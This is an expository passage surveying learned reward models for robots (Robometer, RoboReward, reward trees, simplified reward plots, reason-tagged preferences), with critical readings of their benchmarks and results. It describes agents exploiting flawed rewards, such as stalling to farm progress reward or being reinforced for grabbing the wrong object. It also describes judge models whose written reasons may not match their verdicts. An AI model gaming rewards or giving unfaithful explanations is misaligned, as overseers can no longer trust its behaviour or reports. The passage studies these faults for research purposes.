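Robometer is the ready-made model whose reward led a robot arm to open the wrong drawer more often in *CriticHack*. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters made by Alibaba (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, *ROBOMETER*). Qwen3-VL-4B reads its input as a sequence of tokens, small pieces of text or image, and computes a list of numbers called a hidden state for each token. A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

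During its training, the reward model receives an instruction, eight frames from one video and eight from another. Liang and colleagues insert a progress token after each frame of the first video and one preference token at the end. The progress token after the fourth frame therefore has access to the instruction and the first four frames, while the preference token has access to both videos. Small networks turn the hidden states of these tokens into three outputs: the progress at each frame (from 0 to 1), the probability that the robot has succeeded, and the probability that the first video is better. When the reward model is later used to train a robot, it needs only one video, and its progress values serve as the reward.

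The training loss is the sum of three parts:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal L_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress target for frame $t$ of a successful demonstration with $T$ frames is $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames should get 0.5. The success target is 0 until the task is done and 1 afterwards. Operators often keep recording after they have finished, so the researchers watched ten videos from each dataset and set the finishing point by hand, typically 80% to 95% of the way through. The progress target still measures only time, so if an operator fumbles for half the video, the target keeps rising during the fumbling.

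Robometer trains its preference predictions with the usual cross-entropy loss, but it computes them separately from its progress values, whereas the 2017 method computes them by adding up rewards. No part of the loss requires Robometer's preferences and progress values to agree. Comparisons affect the reward only because the same large network produces both.

### Comparisons without raters

Robometer's training data contain 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people's hands. About 80% are in datasets that the researchers class as expert demonstrations. A program builds the comparisons from these videos in three ways:

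- **Different outcomes:** it pairs two attempts at the same task, and the success beats the failure, or the attempt with the higher progress score wins.
- **Different tasks:** it pairs videos of two tasks, and the one that matches the instruction wins.
- **Rewound video:** it takes part of a demonstration and plays it backwards, or forwards and then partly back. The normal version wins.

Training used 64 pairs of videos at each of 6,500 steps, or about 416,000 pairs in all. No one watched both videos in a pair and chose between them. People contributed indirectly, by demonstrating tasks and by scoring attempts in RoboArena, a project in which human evaluators test robot policies. RoboArena directly supplied 12,379 trajectories, a little over 1% of all trajectories. According to *RoboReward*, RoboArena also records the evaluators' preferences between attempts, but Liang and colleagues used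 the scores to order the attempts in each pair.

Other labels came from machines. A vision-language model had labelled which attempts succeeded in a dataset called SOAR, and the researchers used Qwen3-VL-4B, the network Robometer starts from, to filter out the 45% that looked mislabelled or impossible. Nearly three quarters of the trajectories in the datasets that mix successes and failures come from simulators. The team created some of the simulated failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to the robot's actions.

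The word "preference" can mislead here, because Liang and colleagues say they added no human preference labels. The people who trained the 2017 robot to do backflips could choose the more graceful of two good flips, but Robometer's program has no basis for ranking two complete successes at the same task. Its comparisons therefore can't teach the model that people prefer a gentle success to a rough one. The model also has no direct information about contact forces, as the researchers acknowledge, so it may miss a bad grip until the object visibly slips.

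### What the comparisons add

To test Robometer on unfamiliar scenes, the team recorded failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at three universities. The paper gives the number of trajectories as 976 in the text and 571 in one of its tables. The table below shows how closely predicted progress followed time in successful videos, how well the final rewards ranked attempts at the same task, and how much higher the final rewards were for successes than for failures. The ranking measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer's 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order, if there were no ties.

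| Version | Correlation with time | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full, without rewound videos | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full, without different-task pairs | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full, with Bradley-Terry comparisons | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

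The progress-only model's predictions tracked time almost perfectly in successful videos, but it gave failures nearly the same final reward as successes. Training on comparisons made a large difference, even when the data contained no failed attempts. But the Bradley-Terry version, which scores each video separately, ranked attempts barely better than the progress-only model. Liang and colleagues think the preference token works better because it can compare the two videos directly.

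Removing the rewound videos hurt the model more than removing either of the other kinds of pair, including the pairs of different quality, which were the only ones that could reflect human scores. (Without those pairs, the ranking score was 0.59.) Rewound videos probably helped because they break the rule that later means better, a rule that T-REX's Breakout model may also have learned. Rewinding could introduce its own shortcut, since spilled water flowing back into a cup is easy to recognise as wrong, but the model also got better at ranking genuine failures, so it must have learned more than how to detect reversed video.

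### Scoring 22 models on robot videos

In the *RoboReward* benchmark, a model scores how close a robot came to completing its task by the end of a video, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Most public robot recordings show successes, so *RoboReward* created lower-scoring examples by cutting some videos short and changing the instructions for others. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for that task, partial credit if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a 1 if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, described the videos and planned the new instructions, a Qwen model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the resulting scores. The benchmark also includes real failures from RoboArena, scored by people.

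One person then checked each test example, and the team discarded any that person rejected. The final benchmark has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. The checkers saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it before deciding, so they may have accepted some scores they wouldn't have given themselves.

The researchers also trained two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, by tuning Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples made the same way. The table shows the average distance from the correct score for some of the 22 models. The overall figure is the average across the source datasets.

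| Model | Rank | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

A program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. Four of the 22 models had larger errors. All the general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

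GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped make the labels. It clearly beat the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B overall but did slightly worse on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores. RoboArena also uses a single type of robot and has more natural failures, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

Each model's error varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of household tasks and 1.37 on videos of a two-armed robot handling objects on a table. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 on picking and placing to 1.49 on moving objects without grasping them. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on two arms handling a towel. Some of these datasets have fewer than 100 examples. The datasets also differ in robot, room, camera and task, so we can't tell from these results which of these differences caused the larger errors.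 Filming the same attempt with two cameras, or repeating it on a different tablecloth, would separate these effects.

### From accurate scores to working robots

RoboReward first tested whether a reward model's accuracy matters for training robots in three simulated tasks, with videos as input and labels from the simulator. The researchers saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error, and trained robots with each one. Accuracy correlated strongly with the robots' success (0.83), but most of these reward models were versions of one network, so they may have made similar kinds of mistakes. The error measure also counts a failure scored 5 and a success scored 1 as equally wrong, although an agent will seek out overrated failures.

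They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested it 20 times on each. When a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, the arm's success rate rose from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With RoboReward 8B, it reached 50% and 80%, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, only 10% and 45%. The two models rank in the same order on the benchmark, but two rankings of two models would match by chance half the time.

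Liang and colleagues found a more specific failure when they used RoboReward 4B to train another arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm had picked up the wrong object. That score also ended the attempt and counted it as a success, so training reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task with a corn cob, a pot and a lid, RoboReward did not improve the success rate, while Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%.

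### Judges trained on time order

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model for each kind of judgement, all starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. The progress model gives the current camera image one of eleven values from 0 to 1. The completion model classifies whether the task is done. The contrastive model compares the current image with an earlier one and outputs +1 if the current one is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. Each model can also receive the first image of the attempt for reference. The labels come from the order of frames in recordings of robots, human hands and simulations, not from human comparisons. This assumes that later frames are closer to the goal.

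Tuning improved the judges only modestly. The completion judge's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 69.4%, and the contrastive judge's ranking score from 0.26 to 0.30. The progress judge's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302. But always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, 0.273, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven values, as the training frames were.

The labels may be part of the problem, because a robot halfway through a recording isn't necessarily halfway through its task. The tuned progress judge did much better when measured against the simulator's own signals, ordering 80% of pairs correctly on attempts by a robot trained only on demonstrations.

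Wu and colleagues then used the judges to train that robot further in simulation, starting from a success rate of 55.6%.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |
| Progress judge | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Completion judge | 57.0% |
| Contrastive judge | 56.6% |
| All three judges added together | 55.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

The researchers trained only one robot policy per reward and evaluated each five times. Repeated evaluations of the same policy typically varied by one to three points, so the differences between reward models could easily be due to chance. The robot performed slightly worse after training with RoboReward 8B, the most accurate model on its own benchmark, than it had before. However, RoboReward 8B had been trained to score finished attempts, and in this experiment it scored unfinished ones every ten steps.

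If a robot receives its progress value as a reward at every step and the attempt ends when it succeeds, it can earn more by stalling than by finishing. Hovering at 0.9 for 20 steps earns 18, while finishing at once earns about 1. Rewarding only the change in progress, which works like potential shaping, avoids this problem. The contrastive judge does nearly the same, but it ignores the size of each move, so a robot that moves forward slowly over five judgements and slips back in one gains 4 points per round trip, even if every judgement is correct.

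Wu and colleagues also used the progress judge in a way that gave the robot less opportunity to exploit it. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four real tasks, scored them, and trained the robot to imitate the better ones. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Selected by untuned Qwen3-VL | Selected by progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe in bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
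| Can on cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

Without fine-tuning, the model was already very accurate at identifying whether the tissue was out of its box, but using its choices made the robot much worse at opening a drawer.

### Which concepts come with pretraining

Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential. When they replaced Qwen3-VL with a 500-million-parameter network that hadn't been trained jointly on images and text, the ranking score on unfamiliar scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The replacement was also one-eighth the size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

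Pretraining was far from enough, however. The team tuned the original Qwen3-VL on 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections, and its predicted progress then correlated with time at 0.73. But its ranking score was only 0.10, and it scored successes just 0.008 higher than failures. Robometer scored 0.44 on the same ranking test before tuning on that dataset and 0.80 after. The pretrained network evidently learned to track time more readily than to tell success from failure.

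Matching a video to an instruction seems easier than judging how well the robot did. Robometer's preference output was right for 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks and 82.5% of pairs that showed attempts of different quality. Different tasks often involve different objects, so a model can get many of these pairs right by checking which objects are present. To make this shortcut harder to use, the researchers took half of the different-task training pairs from within a single dataset.

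Large collections of robot videos can also introduce new spurious features. When RoboReward trained its 4B model without the changed instructions and shortened videos, the model's error on RoboArena hardly changed, but its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. RoboReward attributes this to a lack of varied failures. The model may also have learned to predict a 5 whenever it recognized a familiar laboratory, because every video from outside RoboArena had that score in this version of the data. Changing the instruction removes this shortcut because the same video then gets different scores.

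The wording of an instruction can change the reward even when the task is the same. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot makes coffee in several steps. Robometer's predicted progress rose throughout when the instruction was detailed, but with a short instruction it stalled and sometimes fell as the robot worked.

### Explanations in words

A reward model that generates text can also explain its score. Wu and colleagues trained their progress judge to write out its reasoning before the score, but in use it outputs only the score. The contrastive judge still writes a short comparison of the two scenes before its verdict, so it takes about seven seconds per query. The other two judges take less than half a second.

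Such a written comparison may not describe how the model reached its verdict. The text comes before the verdict and can influence it, but training rewards responses whose verdict matches the order of the frames, whether or not the description is true. The model could identify the later frame from the position of the robot's arm and still write a convincing sentence about the object. A fluent but false reason can also mislead the people who check it. If GPT-5 mini gave such a reason for a wrong score, the RoboReward checkers may have let that score into the benchmark.

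A reward model's score may not depend on the reason it gives, even when that reason is true. Suppose the model writes that the gripper is holding the drawer handle and prefers the current frame. Researchers could test whether that sentence matters by changing it to say that the gripper has missed the handle, then letting the model continue to its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence probably had little influence.

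## Can a learned reward be put in a form that people can check?

Researchers can make the reward model simple enough to read in full, so that people can check the rules that produce the reward rather than rely on the model's own explanation. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) fits a decision tree, rather than a neural network, to comparisons. Each test in the tree compares one variable, such as a car's distance from its goal, with a threshold. The results determine which leaf a step reaches, and all steps that reach the same leaf get the same reward.

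### From comparisons to a tree

The method builds a reward tree in four stages:

1. **Estimate returns.** The program gives each whole trajectory $i$ a number $g_i$, so that trajectories people preferred get higher numbers. It ignores what happened inside them.
2. **Assign reward to leaves.** If trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ steps, each step gets an equal share, $g_i/T_i$. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall in it.
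3. **Grow the tree.** Starting from a single leaf, the program tries every variable and threshold, adds the test that most improves the fit, and repeats.
4. **Prune it.** The program removes tests one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between fit and size.

Write $n_{i\ell}$ for the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in leaf $\ell$. The leaf's reward is then

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}.$$

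The equal shares make this easy to compute and to trace back, but they also give credit to whatever good trajectories happen to contain. Suppose a successful ten-step drive has an estimated return of 10 and a failed one has −10, so each step is worth 1 or −1 respectively. The successful car spends four steps facing away from the goal to get round an obstacle, two facing the goal from a distance, and four close to it. The failed car faces away for one step, then drives toward the goal and spends nine steps stuck against the obstacle, facing the goal from a distance. Facing away gets a reward of $(4-1)/5 = 0.6$, and facing the goal from a distance gets $(2-9)/11$, or about −0.64.

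### A tree that rewards facing away from the goal

Something very similar happened in RoboCar, a simulated task in which a car has to drive round four obstacles to a randomly placed goal. Sixty-two people each rated ten pairs of looping videos, shown side by side, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tree received state variables and actions, not images. These are its main tests, in order:

| Test | Reward if the answer is yes |
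|---|---|
| Is the goal less than 1.16 away? | Highest |
| Is it less than 5.84 away? | Positive, but smaller |
| Is the car outside a corridor from −1.64 to 1.68 around its starting line? | Negative |
| Is the goal behind the car, more than about 2.15 radians (123°) to either side? | Positive |
| None of these | Negative |

When a car is 8 units from the goal and inside the corridor, with the goal directly behind it, the answers are no, no, no and yes, so the car earns a positive reward. If it turns to face the goal, the fourth answer becomes no and its reward turns negative. Agents trained on this tree sometimes reached the goal, but at other times made no move towards it. In one episode that ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

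Bewley and Lecue trace both bad rules to the recordings. The car always started facing right, and most successful trajectories drove straight to a goal on that side, so staying in the corridor was correlated with success. Successful cars also often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many failed ones drove straight towards the goal and got stuck. The tree could have penalised touching an obstacle, since contact was one of its variables, but it used the direction of the goal instead.

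The printed tree made the fault easy to locate. But the researchers describe the inspection as a diagnosis of agents that had already failed, so it doesn't show that they would have caught the fault beforehand.

Human comparisons worked much better in two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, where agents did only slightly worse than with synthetic labels. They failed in a navigation task, where the tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third of the maze and agents stopped before reaching the food. The method succeeded in the tasks that participants had ranked as easier to judge.

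One of the researchers also compared clips while agents were training. The first tree for the spacecraft task rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent trained on it crashed. When the researcher spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending too fast, and landings were softer.

### Flying a simulated jet

In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) moved to the harder problem of aircraft handling. They want to capture what expert pilots regard as good flying, but no pilots took part, and programs with hand-written rewards supplied the preferences instead. The tasks were to follow a jet on a straight path, chase one that moves erratically, and approach a runway.

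The reward models took 30 numerical features as input, such as altitude and the distance to the other jet, which the researchers had chosen with help from aerospace engineers. Each model was trained on 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories. The table shows how much performance agents lost by using a learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what they would have lost by flying at random. Zero means no loss, and a negative number means the learned reward worked better than the true one. The figures are medians over ten runs.

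| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, 2022 splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The 2022 rule chooses tests that group steps with similar estimated returns. The new rule directly minimises the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, which helped on every task. Trees still did somewhat worse than networks, especially on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of features that a tree can only approximate with a set of constant values. On Follow and Land, the new trees predicted more comparisons correctly than the networks but produced worse agents, so accuracy on comparisons was again a poor guide to behaviour.

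Bewley and colleagues then inspected the most successful Chase tree, which had 17 leaves. The hand-written reward includes a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned this threshold. Agents trained on the tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The researchers could also trace the learned penalty to 49 comparisons between a trajectory that entered the low-altitude leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf. In all 49, the program had chosen the trajectory that stayed higher.

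The inspection also showed that the tree's distance rules cannot separate a jet at the right distance from one about to collide. The true reward is highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. Another leaf contained a single step from a good flight, and its reward came from that flight, although the jet was very far from its target at that step.

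Bewley and colleagues had the true formula to check the tree against, so they knew to look for the number 20. A pilot reading the tree would have to notice a missing rule, which is probably harder than recognising a bad one.

### Trees that take images

Thresholds on single variables don't work well for images, because one pixel rarely means anything by itself. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore let each test use the whole image. For an input $x$, a simple test sends it left with probability

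$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x\cdot w+b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w$ contains one learned weight per pixel, $b$ is a constant and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. The tree's soft output is the average of its leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. This output changes smoothly, so ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss can adjust all the tests and leaves together.

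The soft output is also harder to explain, because every leaf contributes to it. The alternative, a hard output, uses only the most likely leaf, so a person can read it as a single path through the tree. Suppose a tree has two leaves worth 0 and 1, and a small change in the image raises the probability of reaching the better leaf from 0.49 to 0.51. The soft reward rises by 0.02, while the hard reward jumps from 0 to 1. Below that threshold the hard reward stays at 0, so the agent gets no signal that it is getting closer.

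Kalra and Brown tested both outputs in three domains. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the reward model received only the cart's position and the pole's angle. In the digit worlds, each square of a grid shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward for that square. A program labelled the comparisons in these two domains. The third domain was Atari, where the models received stacks of four frames and learned from the ranked games that Brown and colleagues had published for T-REX.

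| Domain | Tree, soft output | Tree, hard output | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (maximum 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| CartPole, start near the edge of the track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Digits 0–3 (% of optimal return) | 98.9 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0–9 (% of optimal return) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout score | 12.8 / 29.3 | 16.6 / 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider score | 94.9 / 30.2 | 64.1 / 7.6 | 254.9 |

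The Atari scores are averages of the middle half of the results. The number after each slash is for trees trained with a penalty that makes each test send about half its inputs down each branch. The researchers added the penalty because some leaves in the original trees were unreachable. On plain averages, one soft Breakout tree scored higher than the network, 83.5 to 58.3, but its results varied widely.

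CartPole provides the clearest case of a fault found by reading the tree. The agent has to keep the pole upright and the cart on the track, but the tree's tests depended almost entirely on the pole. In the training clips, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position. To check, Kalra and Brown started new agents near the edge. Agents with the true reward averaged 172.0 there, while those with either learned reward failed. Reading the tree exposed a problem that would not have shown up in normal performance, but Kalra and Brown had built the dataset and knew about its bias.

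For the digits, Kalra and Brown switched pixels on and off in a blank image and mapped how each one changed the decision. In the smaller world, a tree with three tests had learned recognisable strokes. One test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the other two separated the digits in each pair. The larger world needed a deeper tree, and the researchers found it hard to tell how that tree sorted the digits.

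In the Atari trees, each test contains a small convolutional network, so reading the weights doesn't help much. Instead, the researchers sorted game screens by how likely a test was to send them left, and looked at the screens at both extremes. The Breakout tree seemed to reward screens with bricks missing, and they found no evidence that it detected the ball hitting a brick. This supports the earlier suspicion that a network trained on T-REX's rankings might give more reward to screens that look like they come from later in the game than to good play.

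In Beam Rider, the tree gave a high reward to screens where the player was about to hit an enemy but a low reward to screens where the enemy was exploding. An exploding enemy and a lost life both produce a yellow flash, which may have confused the model. The trained agents moved to one side, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on the T-REX network did the same, but nobody could have seen the fault in that network by reading it.

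Looking at the screens with the highest or lowest predicted rewards has the same weakness as reading a saliency map, because a person still has to guess what the screens have in common and then test that guess on edited screens.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Trees require researchers to choose a readable model before training. Jenner and Gleave instead start from any finished reward model and search for a simpler reward that favours the same behaviour. They use potential shaping and look for the potential $\Phi$ that minimises a measure of complexity. One measure is the average size of the reward:

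$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\,\big|.$$

One measure favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so a reader has only a few steps to examine. Another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The program needs only the reward model's outputs, so the model can have any internal structure.

In one ten-by-ten grid world, the true reward is 1 at a goal in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised it by adding shaping based on the distance to the goal. Ignoring discounting, a potential equal to minus the distance adds 1 to every step towards the goal and subtracts 1 from every step away, so a plot of the disguised reward shows nonzero values all over the grid. Adding the opposite potential cancels them. Their program found a potential close to this opposite one, and the resulting plot again showed a single bright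 goal. The method also worked when the added potential was random.

The only evidence that the plots are easier to read is the researchers' own judgement, since they didn't test any readers. The goal example is still persuasive, because most people would find one bright square easier to understand than a grid of numbers. But the researchers designed that reward to have a simple version.

Plots of rewards learned from synthetic comparisons were much noisier. In the grid worlds, simplification made the goal somewhat more visible, but the plots remained very noisy and hard to understand. Simplification helped more in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise reflects real errors in the learned rewards, because the same program produced clean plots from disguised versions of the true reward. If they are right,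 a plot that stays noisy after simplification suggests that the learned reward is wrong, even if it doesn't show how.

A simple plot can also mislead people about what an agent will do. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies but aren't equally easy to learn from, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

### Asking raters to tag their reasons

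In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) ask raters to explain their preferences between clips of an agent driving to a goal across simulated off-road terrain with obstacles. A rater who prefers one of two clips also ticks one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

The reward model receives numerical features of each step, such as progress and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A shared hidden layer of 256 units feeds two outputs, one for the reward and one that predicts the ticked reasons. The training loss is

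$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first part fits the choices, and the second fits the reasons. The last part, regularisation, penalises large rewards and sudden changes between steps. The agent then trains on an ordinary hand-written task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by a weight.

Nayak and colleagues collected human answers to 350 queries. The agent reached its goal without a collision 67.5% of the time with the task reward alone, and 77.5% of the time with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.2.

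The researchers evaluated each method on 30 rollouts (complete test drives) across four scenes, so a difference of 10 percentage points is three drives. If the drives were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, and chance could easily explain the result. The researchers also held out only 10% of the queries, or 35 comparisons, to validate the reward model, so each comparison changes the accuracy by nearly 3 points.

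The ablations differ in which parts of the loss were used to train the reward model. Three annotators also judged pairs of drives without knowing which policy produced which, and the last column shows how often they preferred each policy.

| Weight of learned reward | Reward model trained on | Success | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% |
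| 0.1 | Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All three | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons improved on choices alone at both weights, and the annotators' judgements changed a great deal. But regularisation, which needs no extra work from raters, did better than reasons on both measures. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate by 3.3 points at one weight and lowered it by 8.4 at the other, though it increased the average clearance from obstacles at both. The headline figure of 77.5% doesn't match any row of the ablation, where the full method at the same weight reached 73.3%.

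Nayak and colleagues say that the reasons make the reward more interpretable, but the design doesn't guarantee this. The reward and the predicted reasons come from the same hidden layer, and either output can depend on units that the other doesn't use. The model could correctly predict that a rater ticked "safe clearance" while its reward depended mostly on speed. ReCouPLe, described earlier, links the reward to the reasons more closely by fitting the choices through the reasons. To test Nayak's model, a researcher could vary only the distance to an obstacle and see whether the reward and the predicted reason change together.

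### Would a reader notice the fault?

Any tool that expresses a reward in named features depends on somebody having named the right ones. The aircraft study can't test this, because its 30 features include every feature the programs' hand-written rewards use. A direct test would remove altitude from the list while the program still penalised low flying. The tree would probably use whatever features correlate with low altitude, as the feeding robot's reward model used a joint angle when the food was missing from its inputs. A reader might find the resulting rule odd, but altitude wouldn't appear anywhere in the tree.

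Features also have to be in a form that a tree can test easily. A tree that receives the positions of a spoon and a mouth as separate variables can't test the distance between them directly, and needs many splits to approximate it. If the distance is itself a feature, one split is enough. A tree's readability therefore depends partly on the features people designed before training it on comparisons. Reason tags similarly depend on the list people wrote, since a rater whose real reason isn't on it has to leave the reason out or tick something close.

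Image-based trees and Jenner and Gleave's plots don't need a list, but a person still has to recognise what matters in them. Neither the tree papers nor the work on preprocessing and reason tags tested whether people find faulty rewards more often with these tools. The researchers found the faults themselves, and they already knew the tasks and usually the true rewards. Kalra and Brown cite a 2022 study of reward explanations by Sanneman and Shah as an example of human-centred evaluation.

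A suitable experiment would give people who hadn't built the models a mixture of sound and faulty rewards, and ask which ones they would let an agent train on. Some people would see each reward as a tree or a simplified plot, and others would see only videos of an agent trained on it. The experiment needs sound rewards because a readable rule can look wrong but be harmless. For example, the Chase tree penalised moving away from the other jet, which the true reward doesn't mention, and Bewley and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the agent learn. A reader who rejected every tree with an unexpected rule would catch all the faulty rewards that contain one, but would also reject some of the best rewards.
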